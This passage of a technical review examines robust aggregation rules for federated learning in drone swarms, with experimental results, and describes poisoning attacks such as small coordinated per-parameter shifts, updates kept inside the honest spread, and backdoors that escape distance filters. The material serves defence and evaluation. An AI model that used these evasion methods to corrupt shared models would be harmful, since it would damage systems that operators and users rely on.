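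### Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean

Several other aggregation rules also resist extreme updates without a rejection threshold. If we treat the ten scores from the earlier example as updates to a single parameter, the results are:

| Rule | Result | How it uses the ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.5 | Averages all ten |
| Krum | 1.0 | Chooses one participant's value |
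| Median | 1.0 | Takes the middle |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 1.025 | Drops 0.8 and 6.0, averages eight |
| Outlier filter | 1.0 | Drops 6.0, averages nine |

All four robust rules work here. They differ in how much information from honest participants they keep, what must be known in advance, and how they behave with millions of parameters.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each update by summing its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and adopts the update with the lowest score. With n participants, f of them attackers, the sum covers the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which is five when n = 10 and f = 3.

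Krum scores each update using only the distances to its nearest neighbours, because summing the distances to all the updates would let two attackers cooperate. One could send an enormous update that drags the average far away. The other could send exactly that average, which would be selected because it has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. When only the nearest neighbours count, the enormous update doesn't affect the honest updates' scores.

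With n participants and f attackers, the original Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it allows at most three attackers among ten participants. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes the number of neighbours Krum uses and allows any f below n/2, or four attackers among ten. The guarantee weakens near that limit. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error of a similar version is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared spread of the honest updates. Among ten participants, this factor is 6.75 with one attacker and 18 with four. In a large group, it grows without bound as the attackers' share approaches one half.

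Krum may not guarantee progress in training even when only three participants in ten are attackers. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues also requires the true gradient to be large compared with the spread of the honest updates. With ten participants and one attacker, the gradient must exceed about 4.8σ per parameter on average for the proof to apply, but the honest signal in the earlier example was only 0.2σ. Reducing the spread enough to meet this condition would take about 575 times as many images per update. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may still work when it is not met. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor in their formula would be enough.

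Krum also discards most of the honest updates. If honest updates have spread σ, a single one has an error of σ, while the average of nine has an error of σ/3. The variant m-Krum repeats the selection m times and averages the chosen updates, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. But someone must choose m and f, the assumed number of malicious clients, and the rule drops the same number of updates even when every client is honest.

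The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses how well they can perform. The trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. β must be at least the attackers' share, so the swarm has to estimate that share. The median needs no such setting, but it wastes some information, and its error is about 1.25 times that of the average in a large group with normally distributed values.

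Yin and colleagues showed that, when each participant has b images from the same source and attackers make up a share α of n participants, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

(α + 1/√n)/√b

for a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. The second term is the ordinary error of averaging n participants, and the first is the unavoidable price of attackers. The trimmed mean achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The median adds a term of order 1/b, which is unimportant when each participant has at least as many images as there are participants. Unlike the damage to a plain average, the extra error from an attacker has a limit and shrinks as honest participants collect more images.

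These results are less reassuring for large neural networks and uneven data. The formula leaves out the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both coordinate-wise rules can exceed the best possible error by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 for a million parameters. This is a worst case, but it shows that protecting each parameter separately doesn't necessarily protect the whole update.

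Uneven data are a more practical problem for the median. If only one of ten drones sees ships, the parameters that matter for ships may receive one large honest value and nine near zero, and the median ignores the large one. Isik-Polat and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy with 100 participants, a central server and no attackers. On CIFAR-10, where each participant had only five of the ten classes, plain averaging reached about 77.5% accuracy, the coordinate-wise median only 64.5%, and their own outlier filter 77.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, plain averaging reached between 86.8% and 87.4%, the median between 79.1% and 80.0%, and the filter between 82.4% and 84.3%. The filter was more accurate than the median in both tests, but less accurate than plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST.

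The trimmed mean lost nothing in these tests because the experimenters set the trimmed share to the true share of attackers, which was zero. In a real swarm, the share of attackers would be unknown, so the trimmed mean would have to discard some honest values as a precaution.

Designers can also combine these methods. The 2021 survey describes Bulyan, which first selects updates with a rule such as m-Krum and then applies a trimmed mean. It also describes "mean around median", which averages the values closest to the median for each parameter. In *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, a median-based filter runs before a version of Krum that estimates the number of attackers from a sudden jump in the distances between updates. The filter removes enormous updates because even a few of them can make the jump appear too late, and the estimate is then too low. An outlier filter is useful here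 even if it can't stop careful attackers.

### ARFED checks each layer

ARFED, the filter by Isik-Polat and colleagues, examines each layer of a neural network separately. Layers are the successive stages that turn an image into a prediction. After each round, a trusted server calculates the distance between every participant's version of each layer and that layer in the shared model at the start of the round. Measuring layers separately keeps large changes in a small final layer from being obscured in the total distance of a much larger network.

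It then applies the rule from box plots. For each layer, Q₁ is the value below which a quarter of the distances lie, Q₃ is the value above which a quarter lie, and Q₃ − Q₁ is the interquartile range. Any distance more than 1.5 times this range below Q₁ or above Q₃ is an outlier. One outlying layer is enough to remove the participant's entire update for that round. The server averages the remaining models, weighted by image count.

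If we treat the scores in the ten-value example as distances, Q₁ is 0.9 and Q₃ is 1.1. The limits are 0.6 and 1.4, so ARFED rejects the 6.0. The lower limit is unusual, and it means ARFED can reject a participant that returns the shared model unchanged, since that participant's distance is zero.

Isik-Polat and colleagues argue for removing whole updates instead of individual values because the parameters in a network depend on one another. A coordinate-wise median may take the first parameter from one drone, the second from another and the third from an attacker, which can produce a combination that nobody trained. Their method, ARFED, either uses a participant's complete model or leaves it out. The disadvantage is that a participant has to pass more tests in a network with more layers. According to Iglewicz and Hoaglin, the 1.5 rule flags at least one value in 19.8% of samples of ten normally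 distributed values, so even one layer often produces a false alarm.

Isik-Polat and colleagues tracked one honest participant and one attacker in an experiment on handwritten digits with mislabelled images. The honest participant's distances almost always stayed within each layer's limits, while the attacker's almost always fell outside them. In the CIFAR-10 tests, ARFED also removed about as many participants as there were attackers. These results are encouraging because relabelled images produce subtler changes than random numbers do.

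Quartiles break down at about 25% attackers, well below the limit for the median and MAD. Suppose three of the ten participants have a distance of 6.0, while the honest distances run from 0.8 to 1.2. Q₃ is then 6.0, the upper limit rises to 13.5, and ARFED rejects nobody. A filter based on the MAD would give the three attackers robust z-scores of about 22 and reject them. Isik-Polat and colleagues ran their main tests with 10% and 20% attackers, below the 25% limit, and left how many ARFED can tolerate to future work. In a swarm of ten, ARFED can tolerate two attackers if they send equally distant updates.

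ARFED needs little computation because its work grows in proportion to the number of participants, apart from a small amount of sorting. Krum compares every pair of updates, so with 1,000 participants it makes 499,500 full-length comparisons, while ARFED makes 1,000. With ten drones, Krum makes 45 and ARFED makes ten, so speed is a minor reason to choose between them in a small swarm.

### A three-sigma test that uses half a sigma

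Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, propose a filter that is inactive in most rounds. In its first stage, the server checks for signs of an attack by calculating the cosine similarity of each participant's current model to the previous shared model and to that participant's previous model. If any value falls below a threshold, the second stage starts. In their tests with four attackers among ten participants and a threshold of 0.5, the first stage was correct at least 93% of the time.

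The second stage scores each participant by the distance between its model and the previous shared model. The server calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores and removes any participant whose score exceeds μ + λσ. The standard version uses only the network's second-to-last layer to save time. This stage never removes a participant for a low score, so it would keep one that returned the previous model unchanged.

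Han and colleagues call this the 3σ rule, but the bound on z-scores means that λ = 3 can never remove anyone in their default setting of ten participants. Four equally distant attackers among ten can reach a z-score of at most 1.16, so any λ of 1.5 or more would miss them all. This is consistent with their own tests with four attackers in ten, where λ = 0.5 worked best among values from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5.

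At λ = 0.5, against attackers who sent random weights, the filter removed all 400 malicious models and no honest ones over 100 rounds, according to the detection score that Han and colleagues report. The attackers inflate the standard deviation, which helps here by raising the limit. If the honest scores are near zero and four attackers are at distance D, the limit is about 0.66D, which is far above every honest score but still well below the attackers' scores.

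Without an attack, no malicious scores move the limit away from the honest ones, and a λ of 0.5 would remove about 31% of honest participants if their scores were normally distributed. The first stage is therefore essential. A false alarm from a drone that has just flown from forest to port could start the second stage and make the swarm lose several honest updates. Median and MAD would allow a stricter threshold in both situations, because the limit would depend much less on whether attackers were present.

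Han and colleagues' filter has two more features that matter for swarms. First, the server can produce a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that lets participants verify the filter's calculations without seeing the models or thresholds. An elected leader could use the same technique to show that it had run the filter correctly. Second, the filter has a version designed to resist attackers who know the defence. Since every participant receives the shared model, an attacker can use it to estimate its own score. This version instead uses m-Krum to build a reference from the current round's models and measures distances over the full model, so the attacker has to predict what the honest participants will send.

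## The case that a careful attacker stays inside the spread

An outlier filter has to accept some variation among honest participants, and an attacker can send harmful values within that range. Suppose a filter checks a single parameter and rejects any value more than 3σ from the honest mean. An attacker that sends a value 2.9σ below the mean passes. If it is one of ten participants, the average drops by 0.29σ, which is more than the honest signal of 0.2σ in the earlier example. The swarm then moves the parameter 0.09σ in the wrong direction.

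The filter does limit how far attackers can shift the average, to roughly the threshold multiplied by their share of the participants. Without it, an attacker 50σ away would move the average by 5σ, about 17 times as far as an attacker at the threshold would. Whether the remaining shift is tolerable depends on the size of the signal, which is usually larger early in training than late.

Lowering the threshold rejects more honest values. To stop one attacker in ten from reversing a signal of 0.2σ, the threshold has to be no higher than 2σ, which would reject about one honest value in 22 if the values were normally distributed. To stop four in ten, it would have to be 0.5σ, which would reject 62% of honest values. Each false rejection also gives the remaining attackers a larger share of the average.

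Taking the median instead of a filtered average makes the shift smaller but doesn't remove it. The table below assumes normally distributed honest values and attackers that all push the same way. For the filtered average, each attacker is 2.9σ out. For the median, the attackers can be any distance beyond the honest values, because that distance doesn't affect the median.

| Attackers among ten | Shift of the filtered average | Typical shift of the median |
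|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29σ | 0.14σ |
| 2 | 0.58σ | 0.31σ |
| 3 | 0.87σ | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.16σ | 0.95σ |

One attacker typically fails to reverse a signal of 0.2σ under median aggregation, but two succeed. The lower bound by Yin and colleagues shows that some harm of this kind is unavoidable under any aggregation rule.

### A small shift in every parameter

Most filters give each update a single score, such as its distance from the median, rather than checking each parameter separately. This creates a second weakness that attackers can exploit, and it grows with the size of the model.

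In the earlier example with a million independently varying parameters, an honest update lies about 1,000σ from the centre. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) recounts a 2018 observation by El Mhamdi and colleagues that a large change to one parameter barely affects a distance that big. If an attacker adds 30σ to one parameter of an otherwise honest update, the distance rises from 1,000σ to about 1,000.45σ. Honest distances vary by about 0.7σ, so the increase doesn't stand out. After averaging over ten participants, the attack still moves that parameter by 3σ, or 15 times the signal.

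El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, whose second stage, a trimmed mean, removes single extreme values. Baruch and colleagues then showed that many small changes can get past both stages. In a model with a million parameters, shifting every parameter by 0.5σ, with no random variation, puts the poisoned update 500σ from the centre. That is half the distance of a typical honest update, so a filter that rejects distant updates keeps it. A trimmed mean will usually keep it too, since 0.5σ is an ordinary deviation in any one parameter.

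Krum, which adopts the update closest to its neighbours, is especially vulnerable. In the same example, two honest updates are about 1,414σ apart, because their random deviations point in unrelated directions. The poisoned update is only about 1,118σ from each of them. Krum would therefore select it over any honest update, so one attacker would be enough to make the swarm move every parameter by 0.2σ − 0.5σ = −0.3σ.

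A filter with both a lower and an upper limit on distance, such as ARFED, would catch an update at 500σ, because honest updates in this idealised case lie very close to 1,000σ. But it would still miss a shift of 1σ in every parameter, because that shift has a length of exactly 1,000σ.

The shift does harm because attackers who push in the same direction reinforce one another, while honest deviations mostly cancel. The average of nine honest updates is only about 0.333σ from the centre.

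At 0.5σ per parameter, one attacker in ten shifts the average by 0.05σ, which cuts the honest step of 0.2σ by a quarter. Cancelling the step takes four attackers, the most that a median-based filter can tolerate in a group of ten. At 1σ each, two are enough. The filter would reject an attacker that pushed 2.9σ in every parameter, because its distance would be 2,900σ. A distance score therefore limits a lone attacker that pushes on the whole model to halving the step, although the attacker can still reverse the step in a smaller set of parameters.

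These figures depend on honest parameters varying independently. In a real network the parameters vary together, and uneven data scatter the honest updates further, which raises the filter's limit and lets attackers deviate more than in the example.

### Measured damage, 2019 to 2026

Baruch and colleagues tested this attack on image classifiers trained through a central server, with data distributed evenly among the participants. By controlling 20% of the participants, the attacker cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%, and none of the defences then in use detected the attack. Shifting the updates by one standard deviation was sometimes enough to take control of training. The attacker also didn't need to see anyone else's updates. When all participants draw their images from the same source, the attacker can roughly estimate the average and spread of the honest updates from the data held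 by the participants it controls.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) followed with attacks on four aggregation rules whose designers had presented them as robust, and the attacks substantially increased the models' error rates on four datasets. The paper also adapted two defences from work on poisoned training data. One worked in some cases, but neither worked well enough in general. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced an attack called Min-Max. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as maximising the harm while keeping the poisoned update within a bounded distance of honest ones.

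Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) repeated these three older attacks alongside a new one in *XFED*. Attackers in the new attack act alone, without exchanging information, seeing other participants' updates or knowing which defence the server uses. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, 20% of them malicious. "Little Is Enough" is the attack by Baruch and colleagues, and "Fang" is the one from the 2019 paper on local model poisoning, named after its first author. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the last tenth of training.

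| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, no attack | Loss: Little Is Enough | Loss: Fang | Loss: Min-Max | Loss: XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 38.9 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 51.2 |
| m-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 62.2 | not tested | 28.4 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | not tested | 7.7 | 8.8 |

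With plain averaging, the new attack cut accuracy by 76.5 points, to the 10% expected from random guessing. The median reduced the loss to 26.1 points, but a recogniser that loses nearly a third of its accuracy may still be useless in the field. FLTrust did best. It compares every update with one that the server computes from its own small set of trusted images, so attackers cannot shift the reference point by sending more updates. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to keep data off the server. The operators of a military swarm could probably supply the trusted images, though, since they usually have some labelled images of their own.

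The attack by Baruch and colleagues caused a loss of 62.2 points with FLAME, a filter that groups similar updates by clustering, and 38.9 points with no defence. A filter can make an attack worse if it rejects honest updates and keeps poisoned ones. For example, if two of ten participants are attackers and the filter removes three honest participants but neither attacker, the attackers' share of the average rises from 20% to 29%.

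Some of the comparisons between attacks may be unreliable. For two other experiments with different models, the same results table lists identical losses, to two decimal places, for the three older attacks under plain averaging, the median and m-Krum. That is very unlikely if Mouri and colleagues ran each experiment separately. The CIFAR-10 figures above don't have this problem.

A second attack from 2026 sends updates close to the limit of what each defence accepts. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, Zhao, Shi and colleagues trained a larger CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 participants, 100 of whom took part in each round. They report the final error rate rather than the loss of accuracy, so the comparison here is with their results for a crude random attack. With the median, accuracy was 88.6% under the random attack and 16.4% under the careful one. The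 figures were 87.8% and 54.4% with m-Krum, and 79.5% and 10.0% with the trimmed mean. All three defences handled the random attack well, but accuracy was 33 to 72 percentage points lower under the careful one.

Zhao and colleagues limit the attackers only to fewer than half of the devices, so the size of these losses is hard to compare with those in *XFED*. The two papers also report different results for FLAME. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FLAME kept accuracy at 82.1% against their new attack and 85.2% against the one by Baruch and colleagues, which had done so much damage in *XFED*. The studies differed in the number of participants, the model and how evenly the data was distributed. A defence's score against one attack in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a swarm.

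Of these experiments, the one by Zhang and colleagues is closest to a swarm in size, with 20 participants training on CIFAR-10. At most two (10%) were malicious, and each could choose in every round whether to attack. Under the attack by Baruch and colleagues, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 31.9% with the median, from 81.2% to 36.2% with the trimmed mean, and from 82.0% to 37.1% with plain averaging, so the trimmed mean gave almost no protection. Each participant computed its update from one small batch of images, which makes the spread large compared with the signal and gives attackers more room within it. Krum lost only 0.2 points from an already low 73.5%, although the calculation above suggests that it should be easy to fool.

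### Why a backdoor can pass the filter

An attack that lowers accuracy is visible, and Baruch and colleagues note that an operator who sees a model failing can block groups of participants in turn to see what changes. A backdoor is harder to notice because it need not lower accuracy. Baruch and colleagues used 20% of the participants to plant backdoors in models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 without reducing the models' ordinary accuracy, and they kept the poisoned updates within the range that the defences accept.

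The attack barely affects test accuracy because the test images almost never contain the attacker's chosen feature. The feature may be a small pattern that the attacker adds to an image, or something that occurs naturally, such as stripes behind a car. Suppose one test image in 1,000 shows a vehicle with a certain painted mark. If the model gets all of those images wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than it normally changes between rounds. Checking the model on trusted images would also miss the attack unless some of them show the mark.

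A backdoor gives the filter little to detect. An attacker who wants to sabotage the model has to counteract the honest participants' updates, but a backdoor only has to change the model's output for a narrow set of inputs. A large network has many possible changes that do this and hardly affect its other outputs, so the attacker can choose one that keeps its update close to the honest ones.

Honest training also offers less resistance to a backdoor. If an attacker pushes the whole model away from a good solution, corrections from honest participants eventually stop it. But if no honest participant has images with the painted mark, none of them sees the backdoor's errors, so their updates contain no correction aimed at it. Small pushes can then accumulate over many rounds.

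Uneven data also help the attacker. An honest drone that has photographed a rare vehicle may be the only one whose update changes how the model labels that vehicle. An attacker teaching the model a false label for the same vehicle sends an update that is unusual in much the same way, and a filter that uses only the numbers in the updates cannot determine which label is true.

An attempt to plant a backdoor can still fail. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch-recognition experiment, the backdoor mostly failed when three of the ten clients were poisoned, though those clients had far less freedom than an attacker who writes the whole update.

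### How many participants can an attacker capture?

Defenders of simple methods reply that most of these experiments assume too powerful an attacker. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that controlling 25% of the phones that use Google's keyboard would mean compromising 250 million devices. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning to train that keyboard. Shejwalkar had also helped to design Min-Max, so he knew the attack well.

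With plain averaging and no filter, mislabelled data from 0.1% of participants lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and altered updates from 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the same attacks lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4% with mislabelled data and to 73.4% with altered updates. A 10-point drop caused by one participant in 10,000 is serious, so plain averaging isn't safe in every case even at such small shares.

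Robust rules did better, losing less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings when 1% of participants were malicious. This is meaningful evidence because Shejwalkar and colleagues designed their attacks to counter the rule in use. They also found that a simple cap on the length of each update protected the model about as well as more elaborate rules. Against mislabelled data, limiting how many images each participant could contribute was enough.

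These small shares don't apply to a swarm of ten drones, where one captured drone is 10% of the group. The reassurance comes mostly from the large number of participants, not from the rules themselves.

Shejwalkar and colleagues make a different argument about groups of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. They found mislabelled data completely ineffective in these groups, even against plain averaging. They also consider altered updates unlikely, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This reasoning fits a network of ground stations run by a few allied forces, but not drones that an enemy can shoot down, repair and reconnect.

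Mouri and colleagues agree with their critics that coordinating thousands of compromised devices is impractical, so the attackers in their new attack work alone. They think malicious software could spread through a flawed application or a compromised update and then act independently on each device. Drones in one swarm usually run identical software, so a flaw that exposes one probably exposes them all. An attacker could then control more than half the swarm, and no filter that relies on the median would work.

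### Filters that use more than one round's updates

Most of the filters described so far judge each update against others from the same round, so attackers can influence the standard they are judged by. One response is to fix the standard in advance. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) does this during several initial "safe rounds", in which everyone is assumed to be honest. The server measures how similar the participants' last-layer gradients are in direction, splits the participants into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as normal. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores in that cluster. In later rounds, it rejects any participant whose score is too many standard deviations from that mean.

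Attackers who arrive after the safe rounds cannot shift this baseline or inflate its standard deviation. A swarm could plausibly run the safe rounds at its base, before an enemy could capture any drones. But the baseline would then describe training at the base, and an honest drone over unfamiliar terrain might no longer match it. Sameera and colleagues leave updating the baseline during training to future work.

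The GShield experiments used 50 participants with uneven data, half of whom took part in each round. The attackers relabelled images of one class as another. On Fashion-MNIST, with 25% attackers and five safe rounds, the final model trained with GShield recognised 92.3% of images from the targeted class, compared with 80.5% to 88.8% for Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On handwritten digits, the figure was 97.9%, compared with 85.0% to 87.3% for the other methods.

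GShield's advantage was much smaller in easier conditions. With 5% attackers on Fashion-MNIST, GShield reached 95.9% and the other methods 93.3% to 95.6%. Sameera and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 23%, which doesn't match the figures in their table. With 25% attackers and 15 safe rounds, GShield beat FLAME by 0.3 points, partly because every method had more time to train before the attack began.

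GShield has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Sameera and colleagues used only mislabelled images in their tests and leave adaptive and cooperating attackers to future work. A fixed baseline still leaves room for such an attacker, because the filter accepts everything within a certain number of standard deviations. An attacker who took part in the safe rounds would have a good idea of where that limit lies.

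EnCAgg, Zhang and colleagues' defence, requires the server to know that at least two participants are honest. In each round, it reduces the updates from millions of dimensions to the two in which they differ most. It then groups updates that lie close together, using the distance between two trusted participants' updates as the threshold. This can leave some honest updates isolated, so the server tries to recover them by generating artificial points around the edge of the honest group. Any real update that these points connect to the group can rejoin it, and the server excludes the artificial points from the average.

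The honest group doesn't have to be the largest, because the trusted participants identify it. In the CIFAR-10 tests with 20 participants, accuracy was 81.6% without an attack. With up to 10% attackers, it was 81.0% under the attack by Baruch and colleagues and 80.6% under Min-Max. With up to 60% attackers, it was still 80.7% and 80.4% respectively, while accuracy with plain averaging and with the median fell below 20%. This is consistent with the limit of one half for ordinary filters, which applies only when the server has no information besides the updates.

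Zhang and colleagues also tested EnCAgg against attackers who knew its rule and could see honest updates. Such attackers are a concern because EnCAgg discards all but two dimensions, and a change that doesn't show in those two can still affect the average. Accuracy was 97.5% with 10% attackers and 94.7% with 60%. These scores almost certainly come from MNIST, the easier of the two image datasets, because they are far above anything the CIFAR-10 models reached.

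With 10% attackers, undefended plain averaging also scored 95.5%, so the attack did too little harm to show whether the defence works. The test with 60% attackers is more informative, because the best of the other methods reached only 76.1%. It would be more convincing on a harder dataset and with attackers designed by someone other than the defence's inventors.

The requirement for trusted participants is also harder to meet in a swarm than in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues assume that the server knows which participants are strictly honest throughout training. A guarded ground station might qualify, but a drone that was trustworthy at take-off may not be after landing in enemy territory. If the attacker captures one of the reference participants, the filter will compare the other participants' updates with a poisoned one.

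## The case that distance filters remove honest participants

Distance from the median measures how unusual an update is, which is poor evidence of malice. An honest drone sends an unusual update when it has photographed something the others haven't, and the swarm has the most to learn from such updates. A distance filter can therefore remove the updates that make joint training worthwhile.

### Two drones over a harbour

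Suppose eight drones fly over fields and two over a harbour, and all ten are honest. Their updates have these distances from the coordinate-wise median, with the harbour drones last:

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.2

The median is 1.05 and the MAD is 0.15, so the harbour drones have robust z-scores of about 8.8 and 9.7. With a threshold of 3.5, the filter rejects both and keeps all eight field drones.

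Two parameters in the model's last layer show what the swarm loses. One is the weight that links hull-like shapes to the label "boat". The other is a constant that the model adds to the score for "boat" on every image. Assume that the model starts by giving each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, that half of each harbour drone's images show boats, and that hull shapes never occur over fields. One training step of size 1 then has these effects:

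| Parameter | Each field drone | Each harbour drone | Average of all ten | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from hull shapes to "boat" | 0 | +0.45 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Constant for "boat" | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |

Without the filter, the model starts to associate hulls with boats. The filter leaves only drones that never see a boat, so the hull weight does not change, the score for "boat" falls on every image, and the model learns never to give that answer.

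The problem can also get worse as training continues. The field drones' updates shrink as the model gets better at recognising tractors and barns, but the model still can't recognise boats, so the harbour drones' updates stay large. The filter's limit shrinks along with the field drones' updates, which leaves the harbour drones even further outside it.

Other robust rules have the same difficulty. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed that the rules then in use could fail to converge when data differed between participants, even with no attackers.

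### How average accuracy hides a missing class

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 20 of which show boats, and the unfiltered model labels 90% of every class correctly. If the filtered model misses every boat but still labels 90% of the other images correctly, its overall accuracy is 88.2%, a drop of 1.8 percentage points that looks small enough to accept for better security. If its accuracy on the other images rises to 92%, its overall accuracy is 90.2%, and the filter seems to have helped even though the model still misses every boat.

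Per-class accuracy would reveal the problem immediately, because accuracy for boats falls from 90% to zero. For object detectors, the problem is easier to see in mAP than in overall accuracy, because mAP weights every class equally, however rare. If ten classes each have an average precision of 0.60, losing one lowers mAP to 0.54. But slightly worse bounding boxes in every class could cause the same drop, so the per-class scores are still necessary.

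*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports an example of this gap from an experiment on banking and health data. Under attack, a plain average had an accuracy of 0.677 but an F1 of only 0.030, because the model almost never found the rare class. A robust rule raised these to 0.767 and 0.393, compared with 0.841 and 0.722 for a plain average without an attack. The robust rule therefore kept 91% of the original accuracy but only 54% of the original F1. These figures also support filtering, since the rare class did far worse without it.

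Results for individual participants matter too. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for the worst-served tenth of participants as well as overall. On CIFAR-10, under the most damaging of seven attacks, FLTrust was 43.8% accurate overall but only 30.5% accurate for that tenth.

A filter's false rejection rate is the share of honest updates it removes. A single overall rate can be misleading. The rate in the harbour example is 20%, but it would also be 20% if the filter removed each drone at random in one round out of five. Each of the ten drones would then still contribute in most rounds, and the model would learn boats. An evaluation needs the rate for each participant, or at least for each type of terrain.

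False rejections can also harm the participants. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) calls them a common risk with uneven data and lists damaged reputations, exclusion from later tasks and lost payments among the consequences. These harms matter most when the participants are separate organisations, because an organisation has little reason to stay if the swarm keeps rejecting its updates.

### Why no rule can protect every honest minority

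No rule that uses only the updates can remove this problem completely. Suppose the enemy captures two field drones and makes them send exactly the updates that two honest harbour drones would have sent. The swarm receives the same ten updates as it would with the honest harbour drones, so the rule must produce the same model. But it should keep the two unusual updates if they came from honest drones and reject them if they came from captured ones.

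For a single parameter, suppose the eight field drones send 0 and the other two send D. The correct average is 0.2D if all ten are honest and 0 if the two are attackers. The values sent are the same in both cases, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.1D in one of them, and the best compromise is 0.1D. This unavoidable error grows with the number of drones that might be attackers and with D, the difference between honest participants that the swarm has to allow for.

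Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a general limit with a similar argument. They construct two sets of participants, either of which could be the honest ones, and show that any algorithm must do badly for at least one of them. For bowl-shaped losses, the error ε that a rule can guarantee satisfies

ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

Here n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers the rule must tolerate. The error ε is how far the honest participants' average loss remains above its minimum, and μ is a lower bound on that loss's curvature. G and B describe how uneven the data are. At any point in training, the mean squared distance between the honest gradients and their average is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of that average. G limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B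 limits how much the disagreement can grow as the average gradient gets larger.

The guarantee also requires f/n to be less than 1/(2 + B²). This is the familiar limit of one half when B = 0, and it falls as the data become more uneven. The next table gives f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for ten participants. Multiplying these values by G²/8μ gives the minimum error.

| Attackers to tolerate | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 3 |
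|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | no guarantee possible |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | no guarantee possible |
| 4 | 2.00 | no guarantee possible | no guarantee possible |

Doubling G makes the minimum error four times as large. At B² = 3, no rule can guarantee anything if two of the ten drones may be attackers.

The theorem describes the worst case, and real tasks can be easier. Allouah and colleagues used a robust rule to train a simple regression model with three attackers and seven honest participants, each holding a single data point. Training succeeded despite the extremely uneven data. Outside information can also distinguish cases that look identical from the updates alone, such as when a commander knows that two drones are over a harbour or has some labelled pictures of boats.

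### FedSECA and rules that seek the middle

Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2025) criticize these filters most directly in *FedSECA*. They call Krum and the coordinate-wise median "middle-seeking" because these rules keep a small central part of the updates and discard the rest. They object that these rules, and filters that suppress outliers, treat large deviations as malicious when uneven data may have caused them. The swarm then loses the variety that was the main reason for training together.

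FedSECA is an alternative that doesn't discard a participant's whole update for being far from the others. Participants vote on whether each parameter should increase or decrease, and a participant's vote counts for more if the signs in its update mostly agree with those of many other participants. The server shortens any update longer than the median length, then reduces any value whose size exceeds the median size for that parameter. It keeps only the largest 10% of the values in each update and averages those whose sign matches the vote.

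The experiments in *FedSECA* used a central server and three image collections, with two attackers in each. CIFAR-10 had five participants with uneven data. EuroSAT, which contains satellite images of land use, had seven participants, each covering a different region. FedISIC, which contains pictures of skin lesions, had six participants based on the hospitals that took the pictures. Each cell below gives F1 without an attack, then F1 when the attackers enlarge their updates.

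| Rule | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | FedISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.04 |
| Krum | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.04 |
| COPOD-DOS, an outlier filter | 0.87 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.49 / 0.10 |
| FedSECA | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.51 / 0.53 |

Of the three datasets, EuroSAT is the most similar to what drones would see over different terrain. Without an attack, Krum's F1 on EuroSAT was only 0.54, compared with 0.98 for a plain average. Its score was the same under several attacks, which is what would happen if it kept choosing the same region's model. The outlier filter lost much less F1, and it still worked when the attackers enlarged their updates.

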